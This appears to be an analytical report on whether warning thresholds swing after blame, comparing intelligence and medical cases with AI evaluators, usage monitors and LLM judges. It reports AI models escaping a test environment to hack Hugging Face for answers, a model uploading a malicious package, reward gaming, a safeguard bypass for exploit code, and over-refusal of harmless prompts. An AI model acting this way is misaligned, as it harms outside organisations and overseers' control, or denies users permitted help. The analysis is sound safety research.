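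The evidence that the obstetricians were wrong to switch is even stronger. Li and Colby note that switching delivery methods would make sense if the next patient closely resembled the last, but consecutive patients usually don't. The short duration of the effect also counts against learning, because a real lesson about the risks of vaginal birth would still apply later. Patients did slightly worse when doctors switched, with deaths of mothers or babies somewhat more likely and fewer patients going straight home. Doctors with more experience switched more often.

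Singh is more careful about calling a particular decision wrong, because nobody knows how the patient would have done with the other delivery method. But across thousands of births, a doctor who was choosing well should not choose differently because of what happened to another patient the day before.

These shifts are also small. Singh needed tens of thousands of births to detect a 3.6% change in the likelihood of switching, which would not be noticeable in a handful of cases. If fear of another miss caused a change as large as the one in the estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile, its effect was much stronger than the effect on the obstetricians, though the blame after September 11 was also much heavier.

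None of the medical studies measured discrimination. To calculate d′ for warfarin, researchers would have to know which treated patients would have had strokes without it. But an error may change more than the threshold. Li and Colby suggest that a doctor who is uneasy after a bad vaginal birth may order tests, or look for symptoms, that would justify a cesarean. The doctor then has a skewed sample of evidence as well as a lower threshold. Sending officers around the world to look for signs of Iraqi weapons skews the evidence in much the same way.

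Even the laboratory results contain an anomaly. Students in Healy and Kubovy's memory task had a d′ of 0.96 instead of 0.59 when previously seen numbers became rarer, although d′ measures skill and should not change with base rates. Healy and Kubovy suspected that the evidence for old and new numbers varied by different amounts, which would make the d′ formula misleading.

### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

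McClelland's naval example consists of one miss, by the USS Stark, and one false alarm, by the USS Vincennes, which are too few to calculate a rate. The details of the two incidents suggest that the crews had trouble telling signal from noise as well as deciding when to fire.

In May 1987 the Stark's radar failed to detect the two missiles that hit it, and no change of threshold would have helped the crew see them. But the crew had sent only a routine warning to the aircraft that fired them. The navy's inquiry held the captain and his officers responsible and found that the rules of engagement had already allowed them to warn the pilot off and defend the ship. The military then revised its rules for the Gulf to stress a captain's duty to protect his ship. This is direct evidence of pressure toward a lower threshold, much like the 2010 guidance on the terrorist watchlist.

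The Vincennes had one of the most advanced detection systems in the fleet when it shot down the Iranian airliner fourteen months later. According to McClelland, the crew confused the airliner with a fighter on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The inquiry found that the ship's computers correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while men at the consoles reported that it was descending toward them. It attributed the false reports largely to stress and to the men unconsciously distorting the data to fit what they expected. The ship was also exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time.

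A captain who hears that a fighter is diving at his ship in the middle of a battle may well fire even with a high threshold. The attack on the Stark could still have made the captain less willing to wait, or made his crew expect to be attacked. A fair test would cover all the unidentified aircraft that approached American ships in the Gulf, and compare how often crews treated them as hostile before and after May 1987.

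### Governments that do too much or too little

Political scientists have studied governments' underreactions to threats much more than their overreactions. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, tries to cover both. He separates errors in assessing how likely or severe a threat is from errors in the size or breadth of the response, and he also asks whether governments acted too early or too late. In the swine flu outbreak of 2009, for example, the World Health Organization judged correctly how far the virus would spread but was slow to recognize that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu. Many countries overreacted as a result, yet a simple count of alarms would record the warning as correct.

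Meyer classes the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014 as under-reactions, and swine flu, the Iraq war and the closure of European airspace after a volcano erupted in Iceland in 2010 as over-reactions. He treats Iraq as a response that was too large and too broad rather than an overestimate of the threat. This is odd given what inspectors found there, although he admits that real cases do not fit neatly into his categories.

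Meyer proposes three causes common to both kinds of failure: institutions learn the wrong lessons from earlier incidents, separate offices each concentrate on one kind of threat, and officials already want a particular outcome. The first is close to Tetlock and Mellers's cycle, and the second to the idea that each office has its own threshold. He offers all three as hypotheses for others to test. His six cases could not confirm them, especially as he chose each one because something had gone wrong, and any of the three causes might be just as common among governments that responded sensibly.

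Meyer also says that nobody knows whether governments more often do too much or too little. Inquiries usually follow disasters that someone failed to prevent and recommend more warnings and earlier action. He expects this to cause costly over-reactions at first, and argues that it would eventually cause paralysis because governments would receive more warnings than they could act on.

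## Would the people and institutions that watch AI swing in the same way?

Several kinds of institution now decide when to raise an alarm about AI. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have safety teams that test each model before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments, the nonprofit METR tests them as an outside evaluator, and forecasters publish odds on future AI developments. Their record of alarms goes back only to 2019, and most of the useful part dates from 2026.

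The intelligence agencies were prone to swing because threats were rare, the agencies learned late whether they had been right, they took the blame for whichever kind of error they had made last, and the people who read their warnings had a stake in the conclusions. AI watchers face all four conditions, though to different degrees.

### The same pressures in a different mix

There is no well-documented case of the AI harms that people fear most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. There is less experience with these harms than there was with mass-casualty terrorism in 2001, so a single event could justify a large shift. Lesser failures are common enough to count. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs of its own models. It found six in which a model had entered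 real outside systems, or about one in 23,500, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Feedback on these failures was slow. Neither of the first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and a further case that it found in August dated from January. But a developer can rerun an event with different models, whereas no intelligence agency could rerun Iraq's order for aluminum tubes with a different government in Baghdad. Anthropic later put several models through a simulated copy of its worst incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

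AI companies are blamed for too much caution and too little at the same time, whereas the agencies mostly faced one complaint at a time. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026. Within a day it apologized to users for a safeguard that had limited the model's help with developing advanced AI without telling them, Fortune (2026) reported. Two days later the US government ordered it to restrict the same model because its safeguards were too weak. Opposite complaints in the same week should keep a threshold steadier than alternating ones, unless one of the complainers is much more powerful.

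Companies also sell the product they are judging, so an alarm costs them money. The institutes answer to governments that want the industry to grow, and outside evaluators usually need a company's permission to see its models. Most of these pressures discourage warnings about AI, whereas government policy in 2002 encouraged warnings about Iraq. However, critics suspect that companies also use warnings to advertise how powerful their models are.

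Forecasters are freer of these pressures, because they publish numbers and eventually learn whether they were right. They have still been badly wrong. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Models reached it in July 2025. If a forecaster then raises all his estimates of AI progress, he could be overcorrecting or learning from the error.

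### When a falling threshold is right

The same ambiguity affects every AI watcher, because each generation of AI models can do more than the last, including more harm, whereas a country's interest in nuclear weapons may rise or fall. If dangerous cases are becoming more common, the best threshold for raising an alarm falls, and a watcher who raises more alarms each year may be doing the job properly.

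For the watcher in the earlier examples, a rise in the base rate from 1% to 4.3% fully justifies lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5. We can tell whether a drop was justified from the share of alarms that prove real, but not from the hit rate and false-alarm rate.

| | Before | Lower threshold, threats as rare as before | Lower threshold, threats more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are real threats | 1% | 1% | 4.3% |
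| Threshold | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 31% | 31% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7% | Under 3% | 11% |

A watcher's alarms become less reliable if it overreacts and slightly more reliable if it keeps pace with a growing threat. Applying this test to AI would require someone to determine whether the danger behind each alarm was real, which watchers have seldom done so far.

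The argument from rising capability is also easy to abuse, since it can excuse almost any alarm. Danger does not always rise with capability. The newer models in Anthropic's simulation behaved better than Mythos 5, so the chance of misbehavior in each run may be falling while the harm from each failure grows. Anthropic also reports that training is getting harder to monitor as models advance, and when threats are rare, a watcher with poorer evidence should be slower to raise an alarm.

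### GPT-2: a precaution that OpenAI withdrew

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text in fluent English. It withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It published a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and then larger ones in stages. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that this left time to study risks and benefits between releases. In August OpenAI said that misuse of the version with 774 million parameters, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change the plan.

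OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November 2019. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Spammers, for example, had no reason to report what they were doing. OpenAI's threshold did not obviously move in the nine months before the full release. It had said what would stop the release, looked for it and did not find it.

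OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers in 2020 and let people use it only through a service that it could monitor. If it had concluded that it had been too cautious, it would probably have released the model more freely. But it also charged for the service, so caution and profit were both reasons to restrict access, and the case shows no swing in either direction.

### Biology: a reversed burden of proof

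In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed them, but its policy requires them unless the company can establish that a model is far enough below the danger level.

This is the reversed burden of proof that the WMD Commission criticized in the Iraq analysts, but it is easier to defend here. Anthropic said it was acting without having established the danger, whereas the agencies wrote that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons. Its response was also much milder than an invasion, consisting of filters and security measures that it said it might remove later. No one had just blamed the company for missing a threat, and when it released its previous model, it had already said that progress might soon make stricter measures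 necessary.

A result that might have discredited the precaution came nine months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. About 5% of those with AI help finished the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, not a significant difference. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and the group with AI help did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

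Under the beta-shift cycle, Anthropic should have relaxed after the trial, but it instead launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it narrowed the block, and the number of biology questions it diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) attributes this to a retrained filter that is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving to let more questions through. The company gave no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from better detection and how much from a looser threshold.

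In the same announcement, Anthropic said Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated another model as reaching its lower danger level, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher level, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the tests behind such judgments would catch a sudden jump in ability.

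The company's alarm about biology has therefore risen as its models have improved. This could be because the danger is growing or because the company finds it hard to withdraw a warning. Repeating the novice trial with models from late 2026 would help distinguish these explanations, because the original trial tested models from the time of the first precaution.

### An alarm in June and a surprise in July

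On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organizations, as Kahn (2026) reported that night. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a chronology by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not check users' nationalities, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

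This evidence, like the agreement that Iraq's aluminum tubes could work in a centrifuge, did little to distinguish a dangerous case from a harmless one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 could write the exploit, but so could all eight other models Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones. Anthropic had a large stake in this finding, though AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 security experts and company leaders also asked the government to lift the order.

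The government lifted it on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. This is the clearest case in AI of blame leading to a changed threshold. The company considered the reported miss trivial but accepted more false alarms to prevent another.

Three weeks later OpenAI disclosed a far more serious event. Its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to find the test's answers. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organization's systems from start to finish on their own.

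The US government reacted less sharply to this break-in than to the Amazon report. Spencer Fane's chronology lists no comparable order against OpenAI. An executive order had given officials until August 1 to work out which models need a security review before release, but they published no result by then. The framework that the White House showed companies in early August had no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

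The beta-shift cycle predicts this sequence, an embarrassing alarm followed by a muted response to a real event. But the response may have been muted for other reasons. An export order can stop foreigners from using a model but can do little about a model that escapes during its maker's own tests, and the administration had wanted light regulation since before either event. As with the Stark and the Vincennes, one pair of events is too few to show a swing. Some legislators did move toward alarm. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reported that Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory safety tests and disclosure of incidents. Five senators asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated bypass from an unacceptable risk, in effect asking where its threshold is.

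### What the companies tightened

*Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that OpenAI asked three outside organizations, including METR, to check its findings and said it would release its next model more slowly (Coleman, 2026). Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23 and began to search old ones. In the incidents it reported a week later, a contractor's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had, and the instructions told Claude there was none.

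Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because Claude had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic reversed this judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When investigators edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, were much more likely to recognize that a system was real.

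Anthropic changed its verdict by running new experiments and no longer taking the model's own account at face value, not by lowering its threshold. Haste contributed to the first verdict, as it did to the Iraq estimate, because the company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The new verdict was less flattering to Anthropic, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain it.

The search is harder to classify. The records had existed for months, and the company began to read them closely only after a competitor's surprise. When it found that it had overlooked some, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million of these, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This suggests that such incidents were rare, as far as an AI reviewer can be trusted to recognize them.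 No inquiry seems to have run a similar test on the intelligence files of August 2001.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes the company made. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a human. It asked contractors to verify that test systems have no internet connection and that each task has a solution. It also asked them to tell models not to use the internet, which is different from telling them there is none. The tests have since resumed under the new rules.

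Most of these measures improve containment or evidence without changing the threshold. Anthropic had also begun tightening before July. In February it threw away three days of training after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. This earlier tightening makes the company's behavior look less like accountability ping-pong, although the surprise clearly made it move faster.

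### The outages of November 2026

Suspicion of AI spread quickly when several computer systems failed in the week starting November 11. Microsoft's email went down worldwide, a network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures. Online commentators immediately suspected rogue AI agents (Walker 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). The secretary of homeland security suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing. Some people began panic buying (Mathis 2026, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*).

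There was no evidence of an attack by AI or anyone else. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft said its failure did not stem from AI, and that the government and the companies said the outages were unrelated. AI did play an indirect part in at least one. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on urgent repairs to a flaw that AI had helped find in PHP, a widely used programming language. People who suspected AI were therefore partly right about the NSA, though few had that cause in mind.

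Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unconnected. But three outages scattered at random over thirty days will all fall within seven days of one another about one time in seven. Walker reports that the tracking service Downdetector had its highest weekly total of problem reports in a year, yet counted only three major outages in thirty days, when five is typical. These figures do not refute Hawley, because he had more than three failures in mind, including some that Downdetector would not record.

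The episode shows that part of the public and some officials will suspect AI on very weak evidence. It does not show that the events of the summer made them more willing to do so, because nobody measured their suspicions after a similar run of failures before 2026. The number of alarmed posts is also a misleading measure of public suspicion. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) describes an analysis that attributed about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about the outages to suspected automated accounts. Most of the engineers and security experts whom reporters consulted waited for evidence.

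Real signals can get lost in a week like that. On November 24, news came out that attackers had breached an unclassified CIA system. No one has said the breach was connected to the outages.

### Do AI warnings cry wolf?

People have accused AI companies of crying wolf since GPT-2. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded OpenAI's gradual release of the model but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", as MIT Technology Review reported. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. That is a good defense of the staged release, but it does not answer Etzioni's objection to how strongly OpenAI had publicized its warning.

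Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which faced the same accusation. After he published an essay about his fears in October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would favor it. Sacks is right that a warning can serve the company that issues it, but a motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false. Nine months after the essay, models from two companies had broken into real systems.

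Security experts split over the June order, and The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* relays a report that some who signed the letter opposing the order had spent April warning about an earlier Mythos model. They could reasonably hold both views, though the two look inconsistent. Someone may think a model is dangerous and also think that withdrawing it hurts defenders more than attackers, just as an analyst could believe Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and oppose the invasion.

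In *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop* (2026), the technology writer Faine Greenwood thought it unlikely that AI had directly caused the grounding of flights, and blamed technology companies for the public's unwillingness to believe this. On this view, years of warnings and promises can leave people too ready to believe in AI disasters. The cry-wolf story predicts instead that people will stop listening. Nobody has yet followed the same group of people through several AI alarms to see which effect is stronger.

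Anthropic had one small, documented case of people disregarding correct alarms. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one that its automated monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has since made it harder to dismiss a flag.

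## Would automated AI monitors swing too?

Anthropic's software had correctly flagged the flawed training environments, but the people who read the flags dismissed them. Most monitoring of AI use also relies on both software and people, so the warning threshold can shift in either.

### From a score to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence, using classifiers (programs trained on labeled examples to sort text into categories) and language models that reason through a case. Trained staff read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation that rates the risk against set criteria. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible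 risk of harm to others.

A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and somebody picks the cut-off above which a score becomes a flag. Engineers can run the classifier on conversations they have already labeled and measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each possible cut-off. Plotting these rates against each other gives the classifier's ROC curve. Engineers often choose the cut-off by first deciding how many false alarms they can handle. At 10 million conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives reviewers about 10,000 harmless conversations to read each day.

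Each later stage makes the whole system stricter. If the software flags 95% of real threats and reviewers act on half of those, the system catches 47.5%. Reviewers can also make the system better at telling real threats from false alarms, because they see context that the software may not use.

A monitor with a fixed cut-off treats the same conversation the same way the day after a school shooting as the day before. The number of flags can still jump, because many people will ask about the shooting and some of their questions will score high. Some monitors have no fixed cut-off. If reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations each day, the score a conversation needs to get reviewed rises whenever threats become more common. Any other swing has to come from the people who set the cut-off, retrain the classifier, rewrite a language model's instructions or decide what to do about a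 flag.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

The authorities say that in February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to one of the lawsuits that followed, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

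OpenAI staff reviewed the account and banned it, but the company did not tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed alerting them and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. 1News (2026) reported that OpenAI's rule was to alert police only about an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the company said it had seen no credible or imminent planning.

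The software's detection in June 2025 was therefore a hit, and the miss came later, in the decision about how to respond. Who made that decision is in dispute. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer calls it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved. The software did fail to catch a second account that Van Rootselaar opened after the ban, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

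Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) said that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may plan violence without typing the target, means and timing. She added that mental health and behavioral experts now helped with difficult cases, and that under the new rules OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

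At least part of the change seems to have come before the attack, since O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months ago", though a company that ministers have just summoned has good reason to stress what it was already doing. Apart from the timing, this looks like a textbook case of lowering the threshold after being blamed for a miss. The loudest complaint about referrals in those months was also that OpenAI made them at all. When it disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users who threatened others, people were "incensed", according to Al-Sibai in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

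The new rule probably changed more than the threshold. OpenAI stopped requiring a stated target, means and timing, which lets weaker evidence through. At the same time, it added expert review, which improves discrimination if the expert can tell a fantasy from a plan. OpenAI has published no figures that would separate the two effects.

OpenAI faced heavy blame after the attack. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that Altman apologized to the town, that 37 lawsuits over the shooting had reached the courts by early September, and that the province of British Columbia then sued as well. On October 30 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter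 and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. Without an earlier figure, we can't tell whether referrals increased.

It is also unclear how many referrals were right. In one case, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Brazil held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversations. If the boy is never harmed, that won't show whether the warning prevented an attack or was a false alarm.

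Even the looser rule refers very few people relative to the number of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September, so 200 referrals come to about one for every 6 million users. Reporting just one harmless user in 100,000 would mean reporting 12,000 innocent people to the police. In Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), the law professor Emily Laidlaw similarly calls a duty to report every suspicion "just not workable".

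Companies can report child sexual abuse material on clearer evidence than they usually have for threats. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of such material to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. American law requires companies to report the material once they know of it, and software can match a file against a database of known images. There is no such database for threats, and someone who types one may be writing a novel.

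Human reviewers can also overturn a correct warning. According to a lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI shut a man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although the logs named people he was targeting. He was later arrested and charged with assault and communicating bomb threats. If the complaint is accurate, the reviewers should have kept to the software's lower threshold.

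The Canadian government asked OpenAI to revisit messages the company had flagged in the previous year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Counting the old cases that the new rule would refer but the old rule did not would measure the change directly, because the cases stay the same.

### ChatGPT's limits for people in distress

OpenAI tightened and then relaxed another set of limits within two months. In late August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued the company. A week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), it promised new guardrails for teenagers and people in emotional distress. Safety researchers had already suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study behind the idea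 was too small. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the suggestion "fell by the wayside" until months later, after reports of severe harm.

On October 14, 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems, and that the company had now mitigated the serious problems and had new tools.

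His complaint about false alarms is unsurprising given the base rate. OpenAI estimated that month that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. In a million users, it would flag 665 who showed these signs and almost 10,000 who didn't, so only 6% of its flags would be right. Restrictions on everybody would be even less precise, because only about 0.07% of the users they affected would show these signs.

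It is harder to say whether the relaxation was based on a better ability to tell people in crisis from healthy people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two weeks after Altman's post, scored an updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, against 77% for the August version. An MIT lab also found the new model significantly better in simulated crises. These are real improvements in handling crises, but the results do not show how often the model treated healthy people as if they were in crisis, which was the problem Altman gave as his reason for the change.

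In January 2026, three months after the announcement, OpenAI introduced the most obvious tool for telling users apart, software that predicts whether someone is under 18. OpenAI could use it to apply a low threshold to teenagers and a higher one to adults, which works better than any single threshold if the predictions are accurate. When the software is unsure, it treats the user as a minor. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that the software had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing its error rates.

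Commercial pressure may have pushed the same way, since the safer model was less popular with users. *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025) quotes an interview in which Altman said society would work out "where people should set that dial". The dial works like a threshold. OpenAI probably both improved the model and changed its threshold, and it announced the threshold change before it had finished the improvements.

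The limits OpenAI announced in October 2026 were tighter again and mix the two in the same way. Stricter rules on weapons will apply to anyone the software takes for a minor, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), so they depend on the age prediction. New restrictions on discussing past mass attacks apply to every user, whatever their age or reason for asking, so they cause more false alarms about historians and worried parents without making it easier to tell them from would-be attackers.

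### Which changes improved the classifier?

A few developers publish enough data to show whether a classifier improved or its cut-off moved. Meta's Llama Guard is a freely downloadable model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. The model card for version 4 (2025) gives its hit and false-alarm rates and how they changed from version 3 on the same tests. The d′ and c below are calculated from those figures.

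| Test | Version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 65% | 14% | 1.47 | 0.35 |
| English | 4 | 69% | 11% | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| Other languages | 3 | 45% | 4% | 1.63 | 0.94 |
| Other languages | 4 | 43% | 3% | 1.70 | 1.03 |

In English, the new version catches more unsafe conversations and wrongly flags fewer safe ones, so it is on a higher curve, with its threshold in nearly the same relative place. In other languages it barely changed, and the small difference in d′ could come from rounding. More surprisingly, version 4 has the same d′ in English as in other languages, even though it catches 69% of unsafe conversations in English and only 43% in other languages. It tells safe and unsafe conversations apart about as well in other languages, but its threshold for flagging is much higher. The English and multilingual tests use different material, so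 this is only suggestive, but a lower threshold for other languages might close much of the gap.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. An early version blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version cut the success rate of a large set of test attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Treating these results as a hit rate of 95.6% and a false-alarm rate of 0.38% gives a d′ of about 4.4. That figure overstates how well the filters would perform in practice, because the attacks were generated for the test and real attackers adapt.

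A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05% of real traffic. If Anthropic had achieved this by raising the old filter's cut-off, the share of test attacks that succeeded should have tripled, to about 14%. Instead, testers who spent 1,700 hours attacking the new system found one serious weakness. The two tests differ, but a change of cut-off alone is very unlikely to explain the result. Anthropic published too little about its 2026 changes to Fable 5's filters to allow the same comparison.

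### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the monitor and tell it in words what to look for, so its threshold depends partly on the wording. Meta shipped its Llama 2 chat model in July 2023 with default instructions that stressed safety. *XSTest* (2023) tested the model on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The model refused 38% of them outright with those instructions and 14% without them. Users complained, and within weeks Meta recommended dropping the default. This is the second half of the beta-shift cycle, in which the threshold rises after blame for false alarms, and it took one edit to a paragraph of text, with no retraining. Thousands of analysts overreact by different amounts and at different speeds, but a new instruction applies to every conversation as soon as someone saves it.

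The last examples in a prompt can also sway a language model's judgment. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative after seeing three positive examples followed by one negative. A developer who adds last week's missed threat to the end of an AI monitor's instructions could lower its threshold far more than intended. Later models are much less erratic than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so the effect is probably smaller in them.

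Stated penalties seem to change decisions less. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let several leading models decline to answer questions and told them how heavily a wrong answer would count. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was so large that they usually should have. Healy and Kubovy's students at least adjusted part of the way. Declining to answer is not the same as raising an alarm, but the result gives reason to doubt that a judge told "a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm" will act on the number.

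Language models also start with their own leanings. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) had eight of them make 4,800 judgments about whether statements were honest. The models were more likely than people to judge a statement honest, and several judged true statements well and lies badly. Suppose a judge catches 30% of lies and wrongly doubts 10% of true statements. Its d′, which measures how well it tells lies from truth, is 0.76, and its c, which measures its reluctance to doubt, is 0.90. With a neutral threshold it would catch about 65% of lies but doubt 35% of true statements, so its low catch rate is mostly due to reluctance rather than an inability to detect lies.

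The phrasing of the question can matter as much. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) found that most of the models it tested leaned toward answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice reversed when the question was worded the opposite way. A monitor with this bias would have a higher threshold for warning when asked "Is this conversation dangerous?" than when asked "Is this conversation safe?"

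Among the models that made the 4,800 judgments, those trained to reason at length before answering were less credulous than the others. A company that replaces its judge with a newer model can therefore change its threshold without intending to, even without a news event to prompt it.

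## What would keep a warning threshold steady?

A company that replaces its AI judge can run the old and new models on the same conversations to see how far the threshold has moved. Intelligence analysts mostly learn how well they are doing from inquiries after disasters. Tetlock and Mellers propose three steps for replacing that kind of feedback with a running score.

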